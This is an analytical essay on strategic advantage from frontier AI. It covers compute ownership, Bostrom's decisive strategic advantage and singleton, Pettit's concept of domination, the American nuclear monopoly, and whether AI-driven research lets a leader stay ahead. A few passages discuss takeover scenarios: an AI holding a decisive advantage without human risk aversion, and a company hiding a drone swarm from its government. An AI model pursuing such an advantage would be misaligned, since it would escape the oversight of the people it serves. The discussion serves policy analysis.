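# Strategic advantage from superior AI, and the case for treating advanced AI as a common good

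## Advanced AI and who controls it

Strategic advantage from artificial intelligence (AI) is the power that a state, a company or a small group of people gains over others by controlling more capable AI than they have. Many strategists see advanced AI chiefly in those terms. Others regard it as a common good that humanity has reason to hold or govern for everyone's benefit. Both views concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In December 2026, those systems are large models that work with text, images and code and can operate other software on a user's behalf. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the strongest models using specialised chips, nearly all of which come from one manufacturer in Taiwan.

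### How a model is made and run

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to whatever a user types. The weights begin as random values. In training, computers give the program text with the next word hidden, compare its guess with the real word, and adjust the weights slightly to make later guesses more accurate. After trillions of words, the weights encode enough grammar, facts and methods for the model to write fluently and solve problems that were not in the text. Later rounds of training reward it for correct mathematics, working software or helpful answers. A competitor cannot read the weights directly from a model's answers, but it can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation.

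Running a finished model, called inference, is separate from training it. The chips process every request using billions of weights stored in their memory, so every answer uses chip time and electricity. Compute means the chips and computing time that training and inference use. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI chips*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the hardware market. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each can perform about 2.3 times as many basic operations as an H100.

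Much of the debate about sharing AI depends on the difference between the costs of training and inference. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, while the cost of inference rises with the number of users. It cites projections in which the cost of the leading training run grows from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it, a point the philosopher Nick Bostrom made about AI in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, long before such models existed.

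Know-how matters as well as money, so two developers with the same chips can end up with quite different models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computation used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, were worth perhaps another factor of three, according to an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. Together, these gains were equivalent to increasing training compute more than thirtyfold a year. All of the figures date from early 2025 or before.

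### What the holder of weights and chips can decide

Whoever has a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Whoever lacks either has to ask somebody.

Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the weights stay on servers the developer controls and customers send requests over the internet. The developer therefore sets the price, chooses which customers and countries to serve, and can refuse particular uses. It can also replace the model with a weaker one or end the service, and the customer has no copy to use instead. A government with authority over the developer may overrule any of these decisions. Abecassis and colleagues argue that if a country relies on foreign models, the provider could copy the sensitive data that passes through them, degrade or cut off access, keep the strongest capabilities for itself, and build its own values into the answers. They see the country's choice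 as one between dependency and weakness, because a country that used less AI to avoid these problems would risk falling behind economically and militarily.

Companies that own chips also have power over AI developers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. If a cloud company ended such a contract, the developer would still have its model weights but couldn't run them until it found other chips. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds competing models.

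Some developers give up much of this control by publishing open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the copies. It can attach a licence, as Meta did when it barred most military applications of its Llama models, but a licence depends on courts to enforce it and users to respect it. Users still need chips to run the models, but chip owners do not always care whose models run on their chips. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A country can dominate either chips or models while a rival gains ground in the other.

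### What AI can do, and what may come next

As of December 2026, frontier models work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the model plans, writes and runs code, looks things up and corrects its own mistakes, sometimes in a large team of copies. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers proposed in 1859. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. The methods for making models behave as their developers intend remain imperfect.

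Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would go further and do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human experts in nearly every field. Bostrom's early definition includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, which rules out a chess computer. It also rules out companies and the scientific community, because they are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect and do many things worse than one person can, such as holding a real-time conversation. Neither AGI in the full sense nor superintelligence exists yet.

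The reason to expect the second soon after the first is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, because the number of researchers grows slowly. The total cognitive labour of AI systems, which depends on how good they are and how many copies the available chips can run, grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. While the AI contribution is small, it hardly changes the combined total. Once it rivals the human contribution, the combined total starts to grow at something like the AI rate, and the paper forecasts a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

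The speed would vary by field. Mathematics and computer science can advance by reasoning and simulation alone, whereas drug development and particle physics have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. Bostrom thought that the last step, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days rather than years, a conjecture that goes well beyond what the growth rates can establish. But even if the acceleration were slower, it would matter a great deal who held the leading weights and chips when it began.

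### Who holds the models and the chips

Three companies have the strongest public models in December 2026: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Google with Gemini 4. Each of the leading developers decides for itself when a model is ready for customers, and they all have stronger models that they have not released. A ranking of public models therefore understates what the companies can do. Outsiders mostly know only what the companies choose to tell them about the unreleased models.

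The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, estimates that they trail the American frontier by several months or more, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could be as long as nine months. Brookings attributes the Chinese laboratories' difficulties to a shortage of compute, which American export controls and limited capital make worse. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

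Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the most direct estimates of how much compute each American developer uses, as of December 2025. The ranges are wide because Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and their other operations.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
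|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

OpenAI's compute had grown roughly seventeenfold in two years. In 2025 the company used about half of it to serve around one billion users and the rest for research and training. The order in the table may well have changed since then. For example, SpaceX now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

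Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, and Epoch AI's figures imply a total nearer 20 million, so the five had roughly a third. Epoch AI observes that most AI compute is probably used outside frontier laboratories. It runs recommendation systems, advertising, search features and the work of thousands of smaller customers. However, the laboratories' share could become much larger within a few years because they have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

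Ownership is more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter, while all Chinese companies combined had just over 5%.

The distribution by country is similar, but China's share looks larger. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had gone since 2022. It found that 72% of their computing power was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research, 何 (2026) adds that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the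 world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

These percentages measure different things. The 5% figure covers chips that Chinese companies own but leaves out smuggled ones, which are hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a middle value of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China. Abecassis and colleagues use another split, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, which comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 survey of large chip clusters. By all of these measures, the United States has several times as much compute as China, and other countries have little. In the cluster data that Abecassis and colleagues show for October 2025, the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents and the six other members of the G7 together had 79,000.

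The supply of AI chips is also concentrated. Nvidia designs the chips that account for over 60% of world AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

All these shares can shift quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, about 60% of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old, so a change in who can buy chips would show up in the totals within a year or two.

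People disagree about what the holders should do with this position. Anthropic, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, urges American policymakers to help democracies secure "a commanding lead" over China, partly by tightening controls on chips. The company would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized countries to pool their chips, researchers and data and build a frontier model together. The members would share the capability, which would also help them compete with everybody else. Bostrom thought the benefits of superintelligence could be so vast that even a tiny share would guarantee a person a very long and very good life, and he warned against developers who would build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it.

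The economics of advanced AI give some support both to treating it as a shared resource and to treating it as an advantage over others. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, so one country can use a model without depriving another of it. But the chips that run models are scarce, and a secret model may be valuable to its owner mainly because rivals lack it. Which view fits better depends largely on how great the advantage could become.

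## What a decisive advantage is and what domination is

People who write about AI use the word "advantage" for anything from a few months' head start to control of the world. The smallest advantage is a lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the front-runner's current capability. A lead does not by itself give anyone power over others. A strategic advantage is the power a lead can bring, such as a stronger negotiating position or better odds in a war. It is durable if it lasts even when rivals respond by copying or stealing the technology, outspending the leader or forming an alliance.

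### Decisive advantages and singletons

A decisive strategic advantage is much larger. Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defines it in chapter 5 as technological and other advantages great enough for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale traces the idea back partly to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and partly to American officers who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear force.

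Those who want the United States to build such AI before China does mostly use other terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, but a country can be militarily superior and still unable to impose its will. Mateusz's own examples include the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which Mateusz says failed in their political aims even though the United States was far stronger than its opponents. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a few dozen or a few hundred people with stone-age tools have driven off every attempt at contact. That example is weaker because no modern state has much to gain by subduing the islanders.

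In Bostrom's definition, "complete world domination" could mean governing every country or only being able to stop any country from doing what the holder forbids. The definition also doesn't specify how long the domination must last, how sure of success the holder must be, or how much damage it can suffer on the way, so it is unclear whether a state that could conquer the world but would lose half its own cities qualifies. Mateusz's version requires that the holder can impose its values without causing unacceptable moral harm and that its influence lasts. The EA Forum's short entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from attack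 itself.

The singleton is the older of Bostrom's two concepts. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed. Bostrom also includes a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values. Nobody in that world would necessarily have power over anybody else, so we can infer little about people's freedom just from knowing that they live in a singleton.

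Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It could end arms races and stop a state with a technological breakthrough from taking most of the world's resources. But everyone's future would depend on it. When a country goes wrong today, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and its neighbours offer examples of something better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

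A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, whereas a singleton is a condition of the world, and either can exist without the other. The holder of a decisive advantage might choose not to create a singleton, and countries might form one by agreement. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created in advance of new technology could divide the benefits more fairly than one imposed by the winner of a race.

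### Whether willingness belongs in the definition

Pimpale wants a definition that analysts can apply to particular weapons and policies. Under this definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop. Pimpale reasons that current kinds of AI would take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, so several projects may be advancing at once, and whoever can permanently halt the others' progress will eventually dominate them.

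This is easier to check than "complete world domination", though it isn't quite the same thing. Countries whose research has stopped still have their weapons, and a nuclear power might fight rather than accept the freeze. Pimpale therefore adds that a decisive advantage must defeat retaliation, for instance by destroying the other side's missiles or shielding the attacker's population.

The more contentious question is whether a decisive advantage requires the political will to use it. According to Pimpale, Bostrom deliberately separated having such an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale objects that a method an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count. A terrorist group might accept a bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few, but a democratic government would not, so the same pathogen could be decisive for the group and useless to the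 government.

Considering a holder's "will" to attack is sensible when forecasting behaviour, but the definition works better if it includes the checks on the holder and leaves out the holder's intentions. A president may lack the "will" to attack because the legislature would refuse the money, officers would disobey and voters would revolt. Those checks limit what the president can do, so they belong in any account of the advantage. A president may also hold back out of decency, but the capability would still be there for a successor, a usurper or a thief to use, and other countries have to plan for all of them.

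Intentions may also be a poor guide if an AI system holds the advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to artificial systems. One of these is aversion to risk, since most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

### Domination without interference

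Bostrom describes world domination as something that the holder of a decisive advantage achieves. Political philosophers use "domination" for a relationship that can exist even while the stronger party does nothing. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, takes this meaning from the Roman republic, where a slave depended on the will of a master, the *dominus*. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that a person is dominated in a choice to the extent that another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. Interfering means removing one of the options, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

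Domination comes in degrees, and much of it is trivial. Pettit considers it clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties, the choices people in a given society need to flourish, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

A person can dominate others while treating them kindly. Suppose an employer can sack a worker for speaking about politics but lets everyone speak freely at election time. The worker still speaks by permission, which the employer could withdraw tomorrow. Pettit gave the online magazine Persuasion a Roman example, in which a master is so gentle and gullible that his slave can do almost anything. The Romans still considered the slave unfree, because he had a master.

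Critics have complained that this makes domination absurdly common. A strong man could beat up most of his neighbours, and a mob that has not yet formed might attack anyone. Pettit answers the objection about the mob by distinguishing an agent that has the power to interfere from the possibility that such an agent might arise. By the same distinction, a state whose AI models could help it build a disabling weapon within two years does not yet dominate its rivals through that weapon, although they have good reason to worry. The state will dominate them once the weapon works, even if it never uses it.

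Pettit adds that dominators must know about their power, even if their victims don't. In Pimpale's example, an AI company hides a drone swarm from its government. This would therefore count as domination even before anyone outside the company knew about the swarm.

The strong man is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference, partly because the capacity view makes loving carers suspect, since they could easily harm the people they look after. One reply is that a carer who would go to prison for abuse does not have unchecked power. Ian Shapiro objects with the case of a playground bully who could beat any of the smaller children but attacks only the black ones. It seems wrong to say that he dominates the white children just as much. Shapiro is surely right that the black children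 are worse off, but Pettit can accept this, since he thinks that both the power to interfere and the likelihood of interference are reasons for concern. The white children are still safe only as long as the bully's prejudices don't change.

### Wealth, influence and market power

A country does not dominate its neighbour just by becoming three times as rich. Pettit distinguishes being dominated from merely having less power than others. The philosopher Niko Kolodny treats having less power as one form of subordination, which is a different complaint. Wealth leads to domination when it buys the means to interfere with people and nobody can prevent those means from being used.

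Influence works much the same way. Deception and manipulation are forms of interference, but honest persuasion isn't, because it leaves people's options unchanged and describes them truthfully. If officials around the world relied on one country's models for advice, that country would have great influence. It would dominate those officials if it could slant the advice at will and they couldn't detect or stop it.

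Market power is harder to classify. A customer who can switch to a similar product, or sue, is not at the seller's mercy. A hospital system or an army that cannot function without one company's model, and has no legal protection, is in nearly the same position as Pettit's employee. Abecassis and colleagues fear this kind of dependency on foreign providers.

Competition also pressures people without anyone directing it. A government might adopt AI it distrusts because its rivals are doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of Marx by William Clare Roberts in which market forces themselves dominate, since producers must maximise profit or go out of business. Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett disagree, because on their view a dominated person must have a master. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it affects the remedy, since a master's power needs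 checks, while competitors who are all under the same pressure need an agreement with one another.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, just over four years before the Soviet Union did in August 1949. That lead is the closest modern case to a decisive advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann recommended a nuclear attack on Moscow before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb.

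But the Americans had very few bombs. The US Department of Energy gives the stockpile as 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The war plan in May 1949 called for attacks on 70 Soviet cities over about thirty days, and that month a committee of six officers estimated its effects for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), they expected the attacks to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to bring about surrender or critically weaken the leadership's hold on the country. They thought that most Soviet people would become more willing to fight, and that the army's ability to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East "would not be seriously impaired", although fuel shortages would slow it later.

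The committee assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target. This favored the plan, so the committee's pessimism carries more weight. The Joint Chiefs, however, regarded the psychological findings as no more than informed opinion. The committee also considered only the opening attack in a war that the Soviet side had started, and not what years of threats might have achieved. It still thought that early use of the bomb would be a very great military advantage.

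The monopoly was a strategic advantage, but it probably did not last long enough to be decisive by Bostrom's definition. One participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, argues that a ten-year monopoly might have been decisive, which is plausible given how the stockpile grew. The participant also argues that American planners did not know how long they had, since some expected the Soviet bomb to take ten or twenty years. This uncertainty matters because a government that does not know when its advantage will end may wait too long to use it.

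The American nuclear monopoly also fails Pimpale's test. The Soviet programme was secret and dispersed, so bombing could not reliably have stopped it. American leaders wanted to keep the monopoly but were unwilling to fight for it. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* says President Truman acted as though the country would keep it for as long as it could, and that news of Soviet espionage made international control harder to win support for. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* examines why the United States did not use threats or preventive war to preserve its position and, according to Kenneth Blackwell's review, considers every hypothesis.

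The answer is less clear-cut under Pettit's concept. American leaders had the most basic kind of power, since they could decide whether to attack cities with 28 million inhabitants. But the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response, which was an external check on that power. The monopoly therefore gave American leaders a power to interfere that was partial, risky and well short of mastery.

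### A company three months ahead

A company whose best model is three months ahead of its rivals' has a lead and perhaps a commercial advantage, but in ordinary times it has little else. Its customers can switch to something nearly as good, and its government can tax it, regulate it or seize its computers. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets taken by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources.

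A three-month lead would matter more during an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of technological progress in ten years, and at that rate three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. That could matter in a war if the company could turn its designs into working equipment before the others caught up. Even so, the lead would be decisive only if the company could use it to hold them back. Long before then, and without a three-month lead, the company might dominate some people, such as users who depend on it and have no legal protection.

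### A coalition that controls the only frontier project

Suppose that several governments sign a treaty, build frontier AI together and punish any country that builds its own. Pimpale counts this as a decisive strategic advantage for the project's collective leadership, even without any fighting. The project would not necessarily be a singleton, because if its members kept control of their own taxes, territory and armies, it would lack one of the two powers in Bostrom's definition.

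Unlike a loose group of countries that might one day cooperate, the coalition would be an agent in Pettit's sense, because it would have common goals and a procedure for deciding how to pursue them. However generous the coalition was, outsiders would be subject to its power to withhold the technology or punish them unless they had some means of contesting its decisions. Members would be safer if each had a real share of control, such as a veto or chips that it could withdraw. If one member ran the data centres and could ignore the votes, the treaty would mainly hide that member's advantage.

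### A holder who renounces its advantage

A state might acquire a decisive advantage and promise never to use it. Under Bostrom's definition, it would still have the advantage because it would still have the ability. Under Pimpale's, the promise could end the advantage if it removed the plausible will to act, even though every other country would be as exposed as before. That odd result is another reason to keep willingness out of the definition.

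For Pettit, a state that sincerely promises not to interfere still dominates the others, because their safety depends on its goodwill. The promise is worth having, since it makes interference less likely, but it doesn't remove that dependence. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny's idea of subordination, however, a stronger party may be able to end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power.

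To end the domination, the state would have to give up some of its power. It could destroy the weapons, or put the weights and chips where it could not use them without others' consent. A promise could also end the domination if someone could enforce it, but a state with a truly decisive advantage could defeat anyone who tried, so the state would have to accept such limits before its advantage became decisive.

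## Whether a lead in AI lasts

A front-runner can turn better AI into power over others only if it stays ahead long enough to use it. In late 2026, the leads that outsiders can measure are short. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Google was closer to the top than it had been since February. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

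Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, that gap is also a rough guide to how far China trails the United States, at least in one field. The gap fits Brookings's and Ahmed's estimates of the overall gap between the two countries.

These comparisons cover only released models. The internal performance data that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 included three models from August, September and November that it had not released. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes the November model as clearly stronger than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. Counting unreleased models may therefore change little in a comparison of the two companies, but a developer that publishes its best weights has no stronger model to count. The lag of open-weight models is probably longer than it appears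 from public scores.

### What a few months are worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose capability doubles every D months and the follower reaches each level L months after the front-runner. The front-runner's capability is then always 2^(L/D) times the follower's.

| Doubling time (D) | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio with a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
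| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) provides realistic values for D, based on the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured in human working time. Kokotajlo thought that this length was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5. With a lag of six or seven months, the formula gives a ratio between 2.5 and 3.4. This range is rough because the lag comes from cybersecurity tests and the doubling time from software tasks.

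The formula also requires a measure of capability for which doubling is meaningful. Task length qualifies, but a model that can handle two-day tasks is not necessarily twice as useful to a company or an army as one that can handle one-day tasks. An index with no natural zero, such as Epoch AI's, does not qualify, because the ratio of two scores on it is meaningless.

Both sides must also be on the same curve, with the follower reaching each stage L months after the leader. Copying breaks that pattern. If a follower learns enough from a rival's published papers or its model's answers to cut a six-month lag to two, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.6 at a three-month doubling time. A follower that steals the weights has the same model at once, so L drops almost to zero, but L may grow again if the follower cannot improve the model as quickly as its owner.

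### How AI speeds up AI research

Doubling times could become much shorter if AI does more of the research that improves AI. Researchers at a company use its best model to write code, suggest ideas, and run and analyse experiments. Some experiments lead to a better training method, or to an algorithm that gets the same performance from fewer chips. The company uses these discoveries to train its next model, which does the research faster or takes on work the previous model couldn't do, and the cycle repeats.

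OpenAI has already run part of this cycle with little human help. The Decoder, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model carried out the later rounds of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about the direction of Claude's work. It also stressed that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

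The cycle speeds up only if research speed grows faster than the work each new improvement requires. If a new model doubles the speed of research and the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, that improvement will arrive in 75% of the time. If it takes three times as much work, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow despite the better model. In most fields, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

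A shortage of compute could also slow the cycle, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed an equation for this, which Tadepalli explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). The equation makes the pace of software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is the work of both people and AI, and compute is the chips used for research. Ten times as much labour with the same chips would then make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Experiments also take time, since a large training run can last for months and researchers may need its results before they know what to try next.

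Some algorithms help much only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. Some apparent progress in algorithms therefore depends on having ever more chips, and would disappear if AI were improving software on a fixed stock of them. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress over a few months, and their training runs do not grow much in that time. The example also suggests that a follower with few chips may gain little from stealing an algorithm that works best on many.

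### Evidence that the cycle has begun

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

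If these figures are right, AI must be speeding up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that better algorithms are only one source of capability, and labour is only one of the inputs to finding them. Doubling overall progress might therefore take four to nine times as much labour at first, and more later, as the easy discoveries run out. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, puts the current multiple at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at twelve.

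Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and once Tadepalli counts that extra compute, AI's share falls below half.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread that is still running, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have begun using the same method at scale a year or so later. Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the industry's best models to April 2024, and nostalgebraist notes that AI agents were not good enough then to have caused it.

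Whether the lead lasts depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. If Anthropic's unreleased models account for most of the acceleration, rivals cannot easily get the same benefit. If extra chips explain much of it, a rival with enough money could buy its own. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's faster pace kept it ahead for at most about two years before a competitor caught up using the same method. METR saw evidence that might help settle the question, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

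AI is still bad at inventing new research methods by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The test involved a single technique, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones. The result is compatible with METR's, since a model can help researchers code and run experiments much faster without having good ideas of its own.

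### When AI might do all the research

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project treat METR's estimates as a reason to expect full automation soon. They all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

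Ege Erdil, another researcher, expected a longer wait in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His median date for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If the AI Futures Project is right, today's leading companies could enter an intelligence explosion within months of one another. On Erdil's timetable, their ranking could change many times before one begins.

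The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down much. But according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a collection of news reports, Anthropic has delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. A front-runner that waits gives up part of its lead unless its rivals wait too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits that each laboratory would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's data in response.

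### Whether the front-runner keeps its gains

One project might get decisively ahead even without a sudden intelligence explosion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times as fast. Kokotajlo thought that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years.

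A leading AI project could always know more than any single competitor without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo did not expect spying and leaks to speed up as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the American bomb project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more.

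Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and withdrew it. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the mistake with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Projects that relied only on their own discoveries would behave like this. But if 90% of the front-runner's new ideas came from public research, the effect would be like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance would grow only slightly, and the second car would cover it in much less time.

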